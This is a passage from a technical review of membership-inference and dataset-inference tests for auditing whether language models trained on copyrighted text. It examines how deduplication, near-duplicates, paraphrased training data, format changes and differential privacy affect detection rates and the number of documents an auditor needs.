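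The average effect grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of copies, reaching 0.3281 nats per token for 16 copies and 0.7258 for 32. The table gives the results for up to eight copies. Its last column uses the formula for a paired test, $2.487^2/d^2 \approx 6.2/d^2$, where $d$ is the effect size.

| Copies | Average effect (nats per token) | Effect size $d$ | TPR at 1% FPR | Pairs for 80% power |
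|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0232 | 0.61 | 6% | 17 |
| 2 | 0.0396 | 0.88 | 14% | 8 |
| 4 | 0.0802 | 1.50 | 41% | 3 |
| 8 | 0.1593 | 2.21 | 79% | 2 |

Between one copy and eight, the average effect grows almost sevenfold but the effect size grows less than fourfold, because repetition also makes papers differ more from each other. The standard deviation of the differences (the second column divided by the third) rises from about 0.038 to 0.072 nats per token.

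Suppose a developer's raw data contains four copies of each paper and deduplication leaves one. The share of papers that an auditor can identify individually falls from 41% to 6%, so most claims about a single document can no longer be supported. A test on the whole collection needs about 17 matched pairs instead of 3. This is a serious problem for an author with only five papers, but it makes little difference to a publisher with several hundred.

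The sample sizes from the main OLMo 2 experiment need no correction for deduplication, because they are already based on a single exposure. With repetition, smaller samples would have been enough, and deduplication only removes that advantage.

Several of the figures in the table are rough. Each level of repetition had only about 100 pairs, so one or two unusual non-members determined the threshold for a 1% FPR. The formula for the number of pairs relies on the normal distribution, and with so few pairs an ordinary t-test needs one or two more than the formula gives. An auditor with a weaker reference model would need many more pairs at every level.

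Even with eight copies, a flag isn't enough to conclude that a particular document was in the training data. If 5% of the candidate papers were members, 81% of the flagged papers would be members, but if only 0.2% were, 13% of the flagged papers would be.

Repeats can also arise between training stages, and deduplicating each stage separately does not remove them. Banaei and colleagues took Wikipedia pages that were already in both stages of OLMo 2's official training data and gave the model one more exposure to one page of each pair. The AUC was 0.957, or 0.950 when they inserted edited versions of such pages. For Wikipedia pages that the model had never seen, one exposure produced an AUC of 0.900. Another exposure to familiar text can therefore leave clearer evidence than a first exposure to new text.

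### Two comparisons on Pythia

The Pythia models come in two sets, one trained on the ordinary Pile and the other on a deduplicated version. Maini and colleagues ran dataset inference, a pooled test, on both sets with 500 texts. The p-values were more concentrated below 0.1 for the models trained on the ordinary Pile. Larger models gave clearer results with either version of the data.

This agrees with the OLMo 2 results, but Maini and colleagues show the comparison only as a plot of p-values, so readers cannot tell how many more texts the auditor would need. They attribute the difference to stronger memorisation of repeated texts. The way the Pile was split may also have contributed. They mention that its validation texts had been deduplicated against the training part, so a held-out text should have no copy in training, whereas a training text in the ordinary Pile could have several.

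A later comparison found almost no difference for single texts. *AttenMIA* (Zaree, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2026) introduced a membership score based on attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on the tokens before it. The auditor needs access to the model's internals and trains a classifier on known members and non-members. The paper tested two versions of this score and six older scores on Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using GitHub code and Hacker News posts.

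Deduplication changed the AUCs by −0.03 to +0.02. The stronger version of AttenMIA still reached 0.99 on GitHub and 0.70 to 0.71 on Hacker News. Zaree and colleagues conclude that deduplication alone does little to reduce the signals their score uses.

The GitHub figures may overstate how well the tests detect training data. Plain perplexity reached an AUC of 0.86 to 0.87 on the deduplicated models, but Puerto and colleagues found 0.494 for paragraphs of GitHub code on Pythia. The members and non-members in Zaree and colleagues' benchmark probably differ in ways unrelated to training. A classifier trained on known examples could use such differences too, and deduplicating the training data would not eliminate them.

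A small drop in AUC can also greatly increase the number of documents a pooled test needs, especially when the AUC is already close to 0.5. Under the normal model, a fall from 0.59 to 0.58 raises the number needed in each set from about 120 to about 150, while a fall from 0.52 to 0.51 raises it from about 2,500 to about 9,800. Deduplication could therefore barely change the AUC for single texts and still produce the weaker p-values that Maini and colleagues saw with 500 texts.

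Benchmark averages also don't show which texts deduplication affects. It reduces exposures only for texts that occurred more than once. If most members in a sample were already unique, their average score will barely change, even if the few widely copied texts become much harder to detect.

### When the training data contains only a near-duplicate

A membership test usually treats a text as either in the training data or not. Liu and colleagues point out that a text can be absent while a slightly different version is present. They distinguish four "worlds", in which the training data contains only the exact text, only a near-duplicate, both or neither. An ordinary test compares just the first world with the last, so its threshold doesn't account for near-duplicates.

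To measure the consequences, the researchers selected 200 news passages from CC-News that had near-duplicates in the collection and 100 that had none. They then fine-tuned the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model 128 times on small news corpora, including the near-duplicates in half of the runs. In every run, they randomly decided whether to include each selected passage, independently of the others, and the model saw each included passage only once.

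They use some of these runs to estimate how each passage scores with and without training on it. They then check which of the two cases a new score fits better. They set the threshold to flag 1% of passages that were absent from the training data when their near-duplicates were absent too.

When the near-duplicates were present, the test flagged 99.7% of the passages absent from the training data. A positive result had been about 62 times as likely for a member as for a non-member, but with the near-duplicates it was equally likely for both, so it gave no evidence of whether the model had trained on the exact passage.

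Few auditors could train the dozens of models needed to set a separate threshold for each passage. With one threshold for all passages, the test still flagged 61% of those absent from the training data. At a threshold meant to flag 5% of absent passages, it flagged 88%, but only 1.2% of those without near-duplicates. The near-duplicates therefore caused the false positives.

The absent passages looked more like training data than members without near-duplicates did. At the same 5% threshold, the test flagged only 34% of those members. The families could contain up to eight near-duplicates, so the model had often seen most of an absent passage's wording several times, but had seen a member without near-duplicates only once.

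Liu and colleagues found the same problem with other scores. At a 5% threshold, Min-K% flagged 97% of the absent passages with near-duplicates. The least affected score, which compared each passage with paraphrases of it, flagged 58%. In a second experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, and the false positive rate rose from 1.4% to 81%. The near-duplicates in this experiment had a median similarity of 0.60, well below the usual threshold for deletion. Paraphrases that kept the meaning but almost none of the wording caused far fewer false positives.

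Deduplication did not stop the test from flagging passages that were absent from the training data. Liu and colleagues removed the families of near-duplicates with a similarity of 0.8 or more and retrained the models. At a threshold meant to flag 5% of absent passages, the test flagged 92% of those whose closest remaining near-duplicate had a similarity of 0.5 to 0.7, and 99% of those where it was 0.7 to 0.8. The test also flagged 66% to 71% of the absent passages whose closest near-duplicates the researchers had removed, because less similar versions were still in the corpus.

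These percentages come from fine-tuning on small corpora, where one exposure to a passage strongly affects the model. With a separate threshold for each passage, the ordinary test worked almost perfectly as long as no near-duplicates were present. In pretraining, near-duplicates and exact copies should both shift a passage's score far less, so the risk of confusing them could remain, although nobody has measured it at that scale in the same way.

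The overall false-positive rate also depends on how common near-duplicates are. If 10% of absent passages have near-duplicates in the training data, and the test wrongly flags 99.7% of those and 1% of the rest, the overall rate is about 11%. An auditor who reports the nominal 1% would understate it more than tenfold.

### What a positive result says about the source

Liu and colleagues also measured how well the score separates the four cases, using one scale for all passages:

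| What the auditor wants to know | AUC |
|---|---|
| Was the exact passage used, if no near-duplicate was? | 0.87 |
| Was a near-duplicate used, if the exact passage was not? | 0.98 |
| Was the exact passage used, if near-duplicates were used in any case? | 0.75 |

The AUC of 0.98 is useful to an auditor who wants to know whether the developer used the content in any form, because the family remains detectable even when the auditor's version was never in the training data. If deduplication discards a newspaper's copy of a story and keeps another website's copy, the model can still show traces of the story.

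The same result makes it hard to tell where the text came from. A newspaper that prints many agency reports could get a positive result for its archive from a model trained on a competitor's website, or on text that the agency had licensed to the developer. This may not matter if the newspaper claims only that the developer used the wording, but the test would not be enough to show that the developer copied the newspaper's own site or ignored its paywall. When the auditor cannot rule out near-duplicates, Liu and colleagues recommend reporting that the family was used and withholding judgement on the exact text. Proof of the exact source would then have to come from the training data itself, signed records or access logs.

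Pooling more passages does not remove this uncertainty. If every suspect article has near-duplicates in the training data and the held-out articles have none, a positive result shows that the developer used the content in some form, but not that it used the claimant's copy.

The exact wording does have a detectable effect of its own, as the AUC of 0.75 shows. In image classifiers, Liu and colleagues found that near-duplicates made the exact image almost undetectable, with an AUC of 0.52. Language models behave differently because each exposure to a sequence can keep lowering its loss. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests on GPT-2, one more copy of a passage was detectable with an AUC of about 0.87 even after the model had trained on eight identical copies. This fits the steady growth that Banaei and colleagues measured up to 32 copies.

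Under the normal model, with an AUC of 0.75, about 14 passages in each set would be enough to detect use of the exact versions. But the held-out passages would also need near-duplicates in the training data, so that the two sets differ only in whether their exact text was included. An outside auditor can rarely arrange this.

The alternative is to set the threshold using models trained on the near-duplicates, which requires the auditor to know what they are. In Liu and colleagues' experiments with families of eight, an auditor who knew of one near-duplicate still flagged 70% of absent passages at a threshold meant to flag 5%. Knowing two reduced the rate to 19%, and knowing four to 6%. On the open web, nobody can list all the reprints and edited copies of an article. Setting the threshold high enough to cover the worst case also failed, because the test then detected none of the members without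 near-duplicates and only 17% of those with them.

Zhang and colleagues argued that a false-positive rate can only come from retraining the model without the disputed text. If the training data also contains near-duplicates of that text, whoever retrains the model must decide whether to remove them too. The test is for use of the exact text if the near-duplicates stay, and for use of the content in any form if they are removed. Banaei and colleagues left the official training data in place, so their reference model tests for use of the exact text.

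The held-out set can also contain near-duplicates. For example, an author's unpublished draft may share most of its wording with the published version of the same chapter. If the developer trained on the published chapter, the model will also predict the draft better, which shrinks the difference the test measures and can hide real use. Drafts of chapters that were never published in any form avoid this problem.

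Before running a pooled test, an auditor can use MinHash to find and remove held-out texts that closely match suspect texts. The auditor can also search the web for distinctive sentences to find suspect articles that other sites have reprinted, and test those separately. If the articles without known reprints give a positive result, the developer is less likely to have obtained the text only from someone else's copies. The auditor still cannot rule out reprints that the search missed.

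## Training on a paraphrase instead of the original text

Deduplication changes how often a text appears in the training data but not its wording. A developer can change the wording by having a language model rewrite every document and training only on the new versions. The trained model may still learn most of the information in the collection. But the auditor has only the originals, so the test measures how well the model predicts sentences it was not trained on.

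### Why new wording weakens the evidence

The loss, Min-K%, the zlib ratio and the reference ratio all start from the probability of each token given the exact tokens before it. Suppose a newspaper printed "The council approved the bridge in March after a long dispute over its cost", and the developer trained on "Following lengthy arguments about the price, councillors gave the bridge the go-ahead in March". Training raises the probability of the paraphrase. Some of the gain carries over to the original, because a model that has learned when the council decided will give "March" a higher probability in both sentences. The words "a long dispute over its cost" gain much less.

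The loss averages over all tokens, so the tokens that gain little dilute the rest. As an invented example, take a text of 100 tokens and suppose that training on the original raises every log-probability by 0.02. Training on a paraphrase might raise 25 tokens by the same amount (the names, dates and phrases that both versions contain) and the other 75 by only 0.004. The average gain is then

$$\frac{25 \times 0.02 + 75 \times 0.004}{100} = 0.008$$

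which is 40% of the gain from the original. If the scores vary as much as before, the effect size also falls to 40%, and the auditor needs $1/0.4^2 \approx 6$ times as many documents.

If this account is right, rewriting should weaken the scores but not reduce them to chance, and also removing the names and numbers should weaken them further. Experiments on fine-tuned models have found both effects.

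### An ordinary way to make training data

Developers have reasons unrelated to audits for rewriting text. Good text is scarce, and a model trained many times on the same wording is more likely to memorise it. To address this, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had a language model rephrase knowledge-rich and mathematical text, so that its new model trained on the same content in different wording, as described in its technical report *Kimi K2* (2025). Other developers rewrite sensitive records before fine-tuning to protect the people described in them.

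Training on rewritten text doesn't by itself show that a developer meant to hide anything. It matters more whether the developer also trained on the originals. If so, the originals affect the auditor's scores as before, and the rewrites may add to the evidence. The evidence weakens when the rewrites replace the originals.

### Fine-tuning on rewritten documents

Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026), in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, measured how much training on paraphrases weakens these tests. They fine-tuned Meta's three-billion-parameter Llama-3.2-3B on documents from arXiv, Wikipedia, Hacker News, the medical archive PubMed and a sample of general web pages. For each source, they trained one model on the original documents, others on paraphrases that kept the facts and layout, and others on paraphrases without headings, names, numbers or dates.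 Every model went through its documents three times. They then scored the original documents, as an outside auditor would, and compared the scores with those of similar documents left out of the fine-tuning.

Two checks suggest that the comparison was fair. Before fine-tuning, the model's average AUC was 0.50 to 0.51 on every source. A classifier that used only the words of the documents had AUCs of 0.50 to 0.53. Almost all of the separation after fine-tuning must therefore come from the training itself.

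The researchers fine-tuned in two ways. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the model's existing weights and trains a small number of added ones. It is popular because it takes less compute. Full fine-tuning changes all the weights and causes much stronger memorisation. The table gives the AUCs for arXiv text. The reference ratio compares the model's loss with that of OpenLLaMA-7B, an unrelated open model.

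| Fine-tuning method and score | Originals | Rewritten | Rewritten, facts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, average of eight scores | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| LoRA, reference ratio | 0.842 | 0.693 | 0.632 |
| Full, average of eight scores | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| Full, reference ratio | 1.000 | 0.986 | 0.934 |

Under LoRA, rewriting roughly halved the reference ratio's effect size, from 1.42 to 0.71, and it fell to 0.48 when the facts were missing too. Detection of individual documents fell more sharply. At a 1% false-positive rate, the share of members caught dropped from 20% to 7.7% after rewriting and to 1.3% without the facts, barely better than guessing. Results were similar for the other four sources, where the reference ratio's AUC was 0.86 to 0.92 on originals, 0.67 to 0.75 after rewriting and 0.57 to 0.62 without the facts.

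The result depended little on which model did the rewriting. Three language models from different companies each produced a full set of rewritten documents, and on arXiv text the reference ratio's AUC under LoRA ranged only from 0.689 to 0.698. Ertan and colleagues also repeated the experiment on the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, where the same score fell from 0.787 to 0.691 and 0.615. Pythia's pretraining data already included the original documents, which came from the training part of the Pile. That earlier exposure probably contributed little, because the scores before fine-tuning were close to chance.

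Removing facts from the originals without otherwise rewriting them had a small effect on the average AUC. Under full fine-tuning, it fell from 0.96 to 0.95 on arXiv text and from 0.96 to 0.91 on Wikipedia. Names and numbers thus seem to provide little of the evidence when the original wording is kept, but much more when it has changed. The comparison is imperfect because the rewritten versions without facts had also lost their headings and layout.

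Results for a score that compares a text's loss with the loss of its lower-case version support the same conclusion. The score depends on capital letters, many of which belong to names. Under LoRA, its AUC on arXiv text fell from 0.667 to 0.593 after rewriting, and to 0.516 once the names were gone.

A great deal of evidence survived full fine-tuning. Ertan and colleagues put the remaining AUC at 0.7 to 0.8. Their averages for the five sources were 0.79 to 0.86 after rewriting and 0.63 to 0.73 without the facts. The reference ratio did far better than the average. At a 1% false-positive rate, it detected between 75% and 97% of the documents whose rewritten versions the model had trained on. An auditor with a good reference model could have identified most of these documents individually.

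### What the results mean for evidence in court

Ertan and colleagues imagine a dispute between a prosecutor, an accused developer and a judge who cannot see the training data. The judge has to choose a threshold above which a membership inference score counts as proof. They argue that no threshold is stable if the developer can change the scores by rewriting its data, so membership inference alone is not sufficient evidence of copying. They accept that a statistical signal often remains, but argue that it is not reliable enough for a court.

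Their formal requirement is that a text and its paraphrase should get nearly the same score from the same model. The experiments keep the text the same and change what the model trained on, so they don't test this requirement. They show that rewriting lowers the scores of documents the developer used, which leads to missed detections rather than false accusations.

The threshold is also less of a problem for a pooled test, which uses a held-out set instead of a threshold fixed in advance. Paraphrasing narrows the gap between the tested text and the held-out set but doesn't change how to interpret it.

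### How many documents a pooled test would need

Ertan and colleagues tested single documents and did not run a pooled test. They treat dataset inference as a separate matter because it concerns a whole collection. One of their appendices discusses "dataset-level comparisons", but this is a different procedure, in which the developer discloses its training data and someone searches it for close matches to the suspect text. They object that the developer could leave documents out, alter them or add so much other material that the matches become meaningless. These objections do not apply to dataset inference, which works without disclosure.

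The table gives estimates of how many documents the auditor would need in each set for a pooled test of a collection to detect the training 80% of the time at a 5% false-alarm rate. These figures were calculated rather than measured, by applying the sample-size formula for pooled tests to the AUCs measured on arXiv text under LoRA.

| Score | Originals | Rewritten | Rewritten, facts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
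| Reference ratio | 7 | 25 | 55 |
| Loss | 27 | 93 | 281 |
| Min-K% | 156 | 463 | about 1,700 |

An author with ten essays could use the reference ratio to detect training on the originals, but would probably miss training on rewrites. A magazine with a few hundred articles would have enough in every case except the last entry for Min-K%. For the other four sources, the reference ratio would need 14 to 31 documents after rewriting and 62 to 205 without the facts.

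The choice of score affects how many documents an auditor needs as much as the rewriting does. Using the loss on untouched documents takes about as many as using the reference ratio on rewritten ones. The reference model, OpenLLaMA-7B, is not a close match for the model under test. Developers who fine-tune an open model often name it, and that model may make a better reference.

These figures are minimums, like the formula's earlier results. This experiment also trained the model on each document three times in a short fine-tuning run, which leaves a far stronger trace than a single pass in pretraining. It is unknown whether rewriting would also halve the effect size in pretraining. If it did, the OLMo 2 experiment would have needed about 50 matched pairs instead of 13, and a test on the loss alone would have needed nearly 11,000 documents in each set instead of 2,700.

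A fair held-out set also matters more with the larger samples. With a bias of a tenth of a standard deviation, the false-alarm rate would be 7% with 7 documents in each set, 13% with 55, and 32% with the 281 needed for a test using the loss.

Dataset inference might do better than this calculation suggests, because its fitted weights can favour whichever scores still respond after rewriting. It might also do worse, because some of its scores depend on replacing words with synonyms. A model that trained on a paraphrase may have seen those synonyms, which would reduce the original wording's advantage. A simple experiment would settle this by fine-tuning a model on rewritten documents, holding out comparable documents and running the full procedure on both sets. Ertan and colleagues already had suitable models.

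Auditors could also write several paraphrases of a suspect text, score them all and combine the results. One of the paraphrases might be closer to the version the developer trained on than the original is. The auditor would have to paraphrase the held-out documents in the same way, or the test could end up comparing human writing with machine writing.

### Whether the model still learned the content

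Rewriting weakens the evidence, which would matter less to a rights holder if rewriting also kept the model from learning anything. Ertan and colleagues tested whether it did by asking the LoRA models 325 questions about each source. Three other language models graded every answer three times on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training data | Average grade |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 47.8 |
| Originals | 49.5 |
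| Rewritten | 52.8 |
| Rewritten, facts removed | 49.1 |

The researchers conclude that the models kept the useful content. They attribute the higher grade after rewriting to a kind of regularisation, in which varied wording stopped the model from overfitting to particular phrases.

The check is limited because fine-tuning on the originals improved the average grade by only 1.7 points, so the questions hardly distinguish a model trained on the documents from one that was not. Two of the three graders were also among the models that rewrote the documents. They may have given higher grades to answers in a style like their own, which would favour the models trained on the rewrites. The researchers report the grades for LoRA only, although the traces of training were much stronger after full fine-tuning.

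On some sources, training on text with the facts removed did not improve the model. The average grade on Hacker News fell to 39.3, below the 42.1 of the model without fine-tuning, and the grade on general web pages was 45.2 against 45.1. Few developers would accept this for ordinary pretraining data, since they rephrase text to teach a model more facts. The figure of 25 documents is therefore a more realistic guide than 55 for an auditor examining a corpus that a developer rephrased in the usual way.

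### A privacy defence and a disputed replication

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *SOFT*, proposed protecting private fine-tuning data by replacing part of it with paraphrases. They first measured the risk on Pythia models. After full fine-tuning of the 6.9-billion-parameter version, most membership scores had an AUC above 0.8, and a single pass through the data was enough for significant leakage. They report that the defence greatly reduced the leakage while the model remained competitive.

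Ertan and colleagues could not confirm the reported protection. They examined the public code in January 2026 and describe three linked errors:

1. The program adds LoRA weights to the model but then trains all the other weights as well, which is neither LoRA nor full fine-tuning.
2. It saves only the LoRA weights, so the changes to the rest of the model are lost.
3. The evaluation looks for a complete model, doesn't find one and loads the original pretrained model instead.

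If Ertan and colleagues are right, the published code tests a model that has never seen the fine-tuning data, so any defence would appear to work perfectly. When they ran the code unchanged, they got AUCs near 0.5 for the defended model, in line with the published results. They could not reproduce the paper's AUCs of about 0.8 for undefended models, and they say it is unclear how those were obtained.

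The published code may differ from the code behind the paper. The critics also had a stake in the result, because they were comparing the defence with their own method. But anyone can inspect the code, and the failure to reproduce the results without the defence is hard to explain if the evaluation works as intended.

The defence helped much less in their corrected version. On arXiv text after full fine-tuning, the average share of members detected at a 1% false-positive rate was 95% when the model was trained on the originals, 85% with the defence and 43% when every document was a rewrite. With most of the individual scores, about 90% of the documents could still be detected from the defended model. This is roughly what one would expect if most documents had kept their original wording and remained easy to detect.

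A pooled test would lose very little power if a developer paraphrased only part of a collection, because the unchanged documents would still supply most of the evidence. Suppose the developer rewrites a fifth of the documents, and rewriting halves the shift in a document's score. The average shift over the collection falls to 90% of its original size, and the auditor needs about 23% more documents to reach the same power.

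### Paraphrases that share almost no wording

Ertan and colleagues' rewritten documents kept some of the original phrasing. On arXiv text, their measure of word overlap, which runs from 0 to 1, was about 0.34 for the versions that kept the facts. Liu and colleagues changed more of the wording in one experiment from their study of near-duplicates. They replaced the natural near-duplicates of each news passage with paraphrases that shared about 1% of its five-token sequences, and trained the model on these paraphrases once. At a threshold meant to flag 5% of passages absent from the training data, the test flagged 10% of the passages whose paraphrases were used in training.

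For natural near-duplicates, the rate was 88% with the same score and the same kind of threshold, and 99.7% with a separate threshold for each passage. By either measure, most of the effect comes from shared wording when the model sees each text only once.

A pooled test could use even the 10% detection rate. Under the normal model, a score that flags 5% of one group and 10% of another has an effect size of 1.645 − 1.282 = 0.36, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.60. About 95 documents in each set would be enough for the test. The calculation is rough because the real false-positive rate at a given threshold can differ from the intended 5%, and it again concerns fine-tuning on a small corpus. But it suggests that a pooled test can detect the use of a collection after a model has made one pass through paraphrases with almost entirely new wording.

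Repeated training makes the trace much stronger. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 for several passes on paraphrases of short news items from the AG-News collection. The paraphrases again shared almost no five-token sequences with the originals. Loss on the original items then separated those whose paraphrases had been in the training data from those whose paraphrases had not, with an AUC of 0.89. By the formula, five documents in each set would be enough. Together with the high AUCs that Ertan and colleagues found after full fine-tuning, this is evidence that membership scores respond to more than surface wording. With enough training, learning the content also makes the original wording easier to predict.

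### The same text in another format

An auditor's copy of a text can differ from the developer's even if nobody has paraphrased it. This is common with scientific papers. Authors write many of them in LaTeX, which mixes the text with typesetting commands, while readers usually see a PDF. The sentences are the same in both, but text extracted from a PDF tends to have broken lines, stray page numbers and garbled equations. A model trained on the LaTeX source has therefore learned a sequence of tokens that partly differs from the PDF text.

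In Banaei and colleagues' OLMo 2 experiment, the model had trained on the LaTeX sources of papers. When the researchers scored PDF versions instead, the effect shrank by about two thirds, to 0.35 of its original size (uncertainty interval 0.10 to 0.53). This reduction was larger than the one rewriting caused in Ertan and colleagues' LoRA experiments, but the two studies differ too much for a close comparison.

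For papers that the model had seen once, 17 matched pairs were enough for a pooled test with the right format. If the spread of the differences stays the same, an effect 0.35 times as large requires about 140 pairs. The ends of the interval correspond to 60 and 1,700 pairs, so the measurement is too imprecise for an auditor to plan with.

Much of this loss is avoidable. A newspaper should test the text of its web pages before the files from its editorial system, since a crawler would have collected the web pages. An academic publisher can test both the LaTeX and the PDF versions if it corrects for testing twice. The held-out documents must be in the same format as the suspect ones. If a publisher compared published PDFs with LaTeX drafts, the difference in format could easily outweigh any effect of training.

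### Training on another model's output

Other language models produced all the rewritten documents in Ertan and colleagues' study, so the results already cover one kind of machine-made substitute, in which the rewriting model is given the original text and follows it closely. A developer may instead train on textbooks, answers or stories that an older model, itself trained on the disputed collection, wrote without being given any source text. The collection's content then passes through the older model's weights, and much of it is probably lost. Neither Ertan and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues tested this case.

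A positive result here would show at most that some of the collection's content had reached the newer model. That model's developer might never have had the collection, and might not know what the older model had trained on.

Machine-written training data can also distort the auditor's comparisons. A model trained on a lot of it may predict an artificial held-out set unusually well. The artificial documents would then look more like training data than they should, and the auditor could miss real use of the collection. Repeating the test on a model that did not train on the collection would reveal the problem only if that model had also trained on a lot of machine-written text.

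The reference model must not have trained on a rewrite of the collection either, or subtracting its loss would remove part of the evidence. As more developers train on the output of each other's models, reference models with no exposure to a widely used collection will become harder to find.

### What counts as training on the corpus

Researchers disagree about what a test should find when a model has trained only on a rewrite of a text. Ertan and colleagues ask whether the developer used the text or "a semantically equivalent variant", so under their definition a negative result is a miss. Liu and colleagues distinguish the exact text from the family of texts that share its content, so under theirs a positive result is a false positive. The passages that made up Liu and colleagues' 10% of false positives would be correct detections under Ertan and colleagues' definition.

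Other researchers have proposed counting a text as a member if it is close enough in meaning to a training text. Liu and colleagues prefer to report the two findings separately, because a single broad definition doesn't show whether the exact text was there. They also cite Mangaokar and colleagues, who report that even the broader definition becomes unreliable when somebody manipulates the training data.

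There is a good argument for the broad definition when the claim is about a whole collection. Zhang, Das and colleagues held that the model should be compared with the one the developer would have trained without the disputed text. Without a newspaper's own copy of an article, the developer could still have used another website's reprint. But a rewrite that the developer commissioned would not exist without the original, so whatever the model learned from it is an effect of using the collection.

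A test cannot distinguish training on the developer's rewrite of an article from training on an independent account of the same events. When the exact wording is in the training data, a model's familiarity with it helps to distinguish the article from other accounts. A model trained on a rewrite is mostly familiar with names, dates and the course of events, which it could have learned from a rival newspaper or an encyclopaedia. The auditor would need held-out articles about events that other writers covered just as widely. A positive result would be stronger evidence if the articles were exclusive reports and nobody else had the facts.

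A test score cannot establish whether training on a rewrite infringes anyone's rights. Ertan and colleagues point out that copyright protects more than exact copies. But it does not protect facts as such, and a rewrite may keep little of an article except its facts. Courts may also reach a decision without any test. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a US federal court ruled on the use of books to train a model. According to Ertan and colleagues, the court relied entirely on documents and the company's admissions.

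A developer that claims to have trained only on rewrites can support the claim by handing them over. An auditor with enough computing power could then train comparison models on the rewrites alone and check whether the accused model predicts the originals better than they do. In Liu and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, the exact text remained detectable with an AUC of 1.00 even when the training data always included its paraphrases. The difference would be much smaller after pretraining, and the auditor would have to pool many documents to detect it.

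## Training with differential privacy

Differential privacy changes the training algorithm instead of the text, so that no single piece of the data can have much influence on the finished model. Developers use it mainly to protect the people whose records they train on. Unlike deduplication and rewriting, it sets a mathematical limit on how well any membership test can work.

### What the guarantee promises

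Training involves chance, so running the same algorithm twice on the same data usually produces two different models. Differential privacy compares the probabilities of the possible models under two datasets, $D$ and $D'$, which are identical except that one contains one extra unit, such as a document. A training algorithm $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible models,

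$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

The smaller $\varepsilon$ is, the less the extra unit can change the probabilities. The second number, $\delta$, is a tiny allowance for rare outcomes that break the $e^\varepsilon$ limit.

*Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019) explains the definition as a limit on tests. Let $D$ contain the disputed document and $D'$ lack it, and let $S$ be the set of models for which the auditor's test is positive. The left side is then the probability of detecting the document, and the probability on the right is the false-alarm rate $\alpha$. Any test with this false-alarm rate therefore detects the document with probability at most $e^{\varepsilon}\alpha + \delta$.

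With $\varepsilon = 2$ and a negligible $\delta$, a test with a 1% false-alarm rate detects a document at most 7.4% of the time. With $\varepsilon = 3$ the limit is 20%. With $\varepsilon = 5$ the inequality gives 148%, so it doesn't limit the detection rate. Applying the same inequality to negative results shows only that the test must miss the document at least 0.7% of the time. Experiments on language models often use $\varepsilon$ between 3 and 8, so any strong protection observed in them is much stronger than the guarantee.

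### How DP-SGD works

The standard way to obtain the guarantee is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD, which Sha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DP-SelFT*, summarise along with its main properties. Ordinary training repeatedly takes a batch of records, computes the gradient (the direction in which the parameters should move to lower the loss) and takes a small step. DP-SGD alters each step:

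1. The developer draws a random batch, in the simplest version by including every record independently with a small probability $q$.
2. For each record $i$ in the batch, the developer computes a separate gradient $g_i$. Ordinary training needs only their total.
3. The developer clips each gradient to a maximum length $C$, so that $\tilde g_i = g_i / \max(1, \lVert g_i\rVert / C)$. With $C = 1$, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to a fifth of its size, and one of length 0.5 stays as it is.
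4. The developer adds up the clipped gradients, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to every coordinate, divides by the batch size $B$ and updates the parameters with step size $\eta$:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \frac{\eta}{B}\left(\sum_i \tilde g_i + \xi\right), \qquad \xi \sim N(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)$$

Clipping limits how much one record can change the model, and the noise hides a change of that size. The noise multiplier is $\sigma$.

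Every update leaks a little about the records in its batch, so the developer has to account for the total leakage over all steps. Adding up the $\varepsilon$ of each step gives a valid but very loose upper bound. Modern accounting programs track the distribution of the evidence that each step could give an observer, and combine these distributions over the full run.

The guarantee of differential privacy holds under any further computation on the trained model, provided the computation does not use the protected data again. The guarantee therefore limits every test that an auditor runs on the model, even after later training on other material. It also applies to synthetic text, a form of rewriting, if the model that generated the text was trained privately.

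### The unit of protection

The developer chooses the unit that the guarantee covers. If the unit is a sequence of tokens, the guarantee covers one passage of a book, and if it is an author, the guarantee covers everything that person wrote. Only a guarantee that treats the whole collection as one unit directly limits the test a publisher would run on its archive.

*Mind the Privacy Unit!* (Chua, Huang and colleagues, 2024) shows that protection is uneven when the privacy unit is too small. In its dataset of 240,173 emails from the energy company Enron, the median sender wrote two emails and the most prolific wrote 5,049. If the unit is one email, the most prolific sender has far weaker protection than the median sender. The paper also uses book summaries, with an average of 52 records per book.

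They compared two ways to protect each sender or book as a whole. One keeps at most $k$ records from each and adds enough noise to mask all $k$. The other samples users instead of records, averages the gradients of several records from each user, and clips the average. With the second method, a publisher treated as one user would contribute one clipped gradient to a step, however large its archive.

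User-level protection raised perplexity substantially on the emails. With ten emails per sender, a fine-tuned GPT-2 with 125 million parameters had a perplexity of 19.5 without privacy, 28.5 at $\varepsilon = 8$ and 35.2 at $\varepsilon = 1$. On the book summaries, the first method raised perplexity only from 25.6 to 27.0 at $\varepsilon = 8$ and 27.3 at $\varepsilon = 1$, but fine-tuning on the summaries may also have improved the model less even without privacy.

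A strong privacy guarantee for a whole archive would defeat a pooled test, but it also means that the model would be nearly the same without the archive. The model could still learn what thousands of publishers' archives have in common, but little that appears in only one of them. A developer who wants a particular archive for its exclusive content therefore has little reason to train this way.

### What the guarantee means for a pooled test

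Dong and colleagues proposed describing the guarantee with a single number, $\mu$, because pairs of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ make it awkward to work out how evidence accumulates. Training satisfies $\mu$-Gaussian differential privacy if deciding whether a record was used is at least as hard as deciding, from one draw, whether a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 has mean 0 or mean $\mu$.

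The parameter $\mu$ is therefore an upper limit on the effect size, and the earlier formula for the AUC turns it into a ceiling:

$$\text{AUC} \le \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt 2}\right)$$

For $\mu = 0.3$ the ceiling is 0.584, and at a 1% false-positive rate no test can catch more than 2.1% of members.

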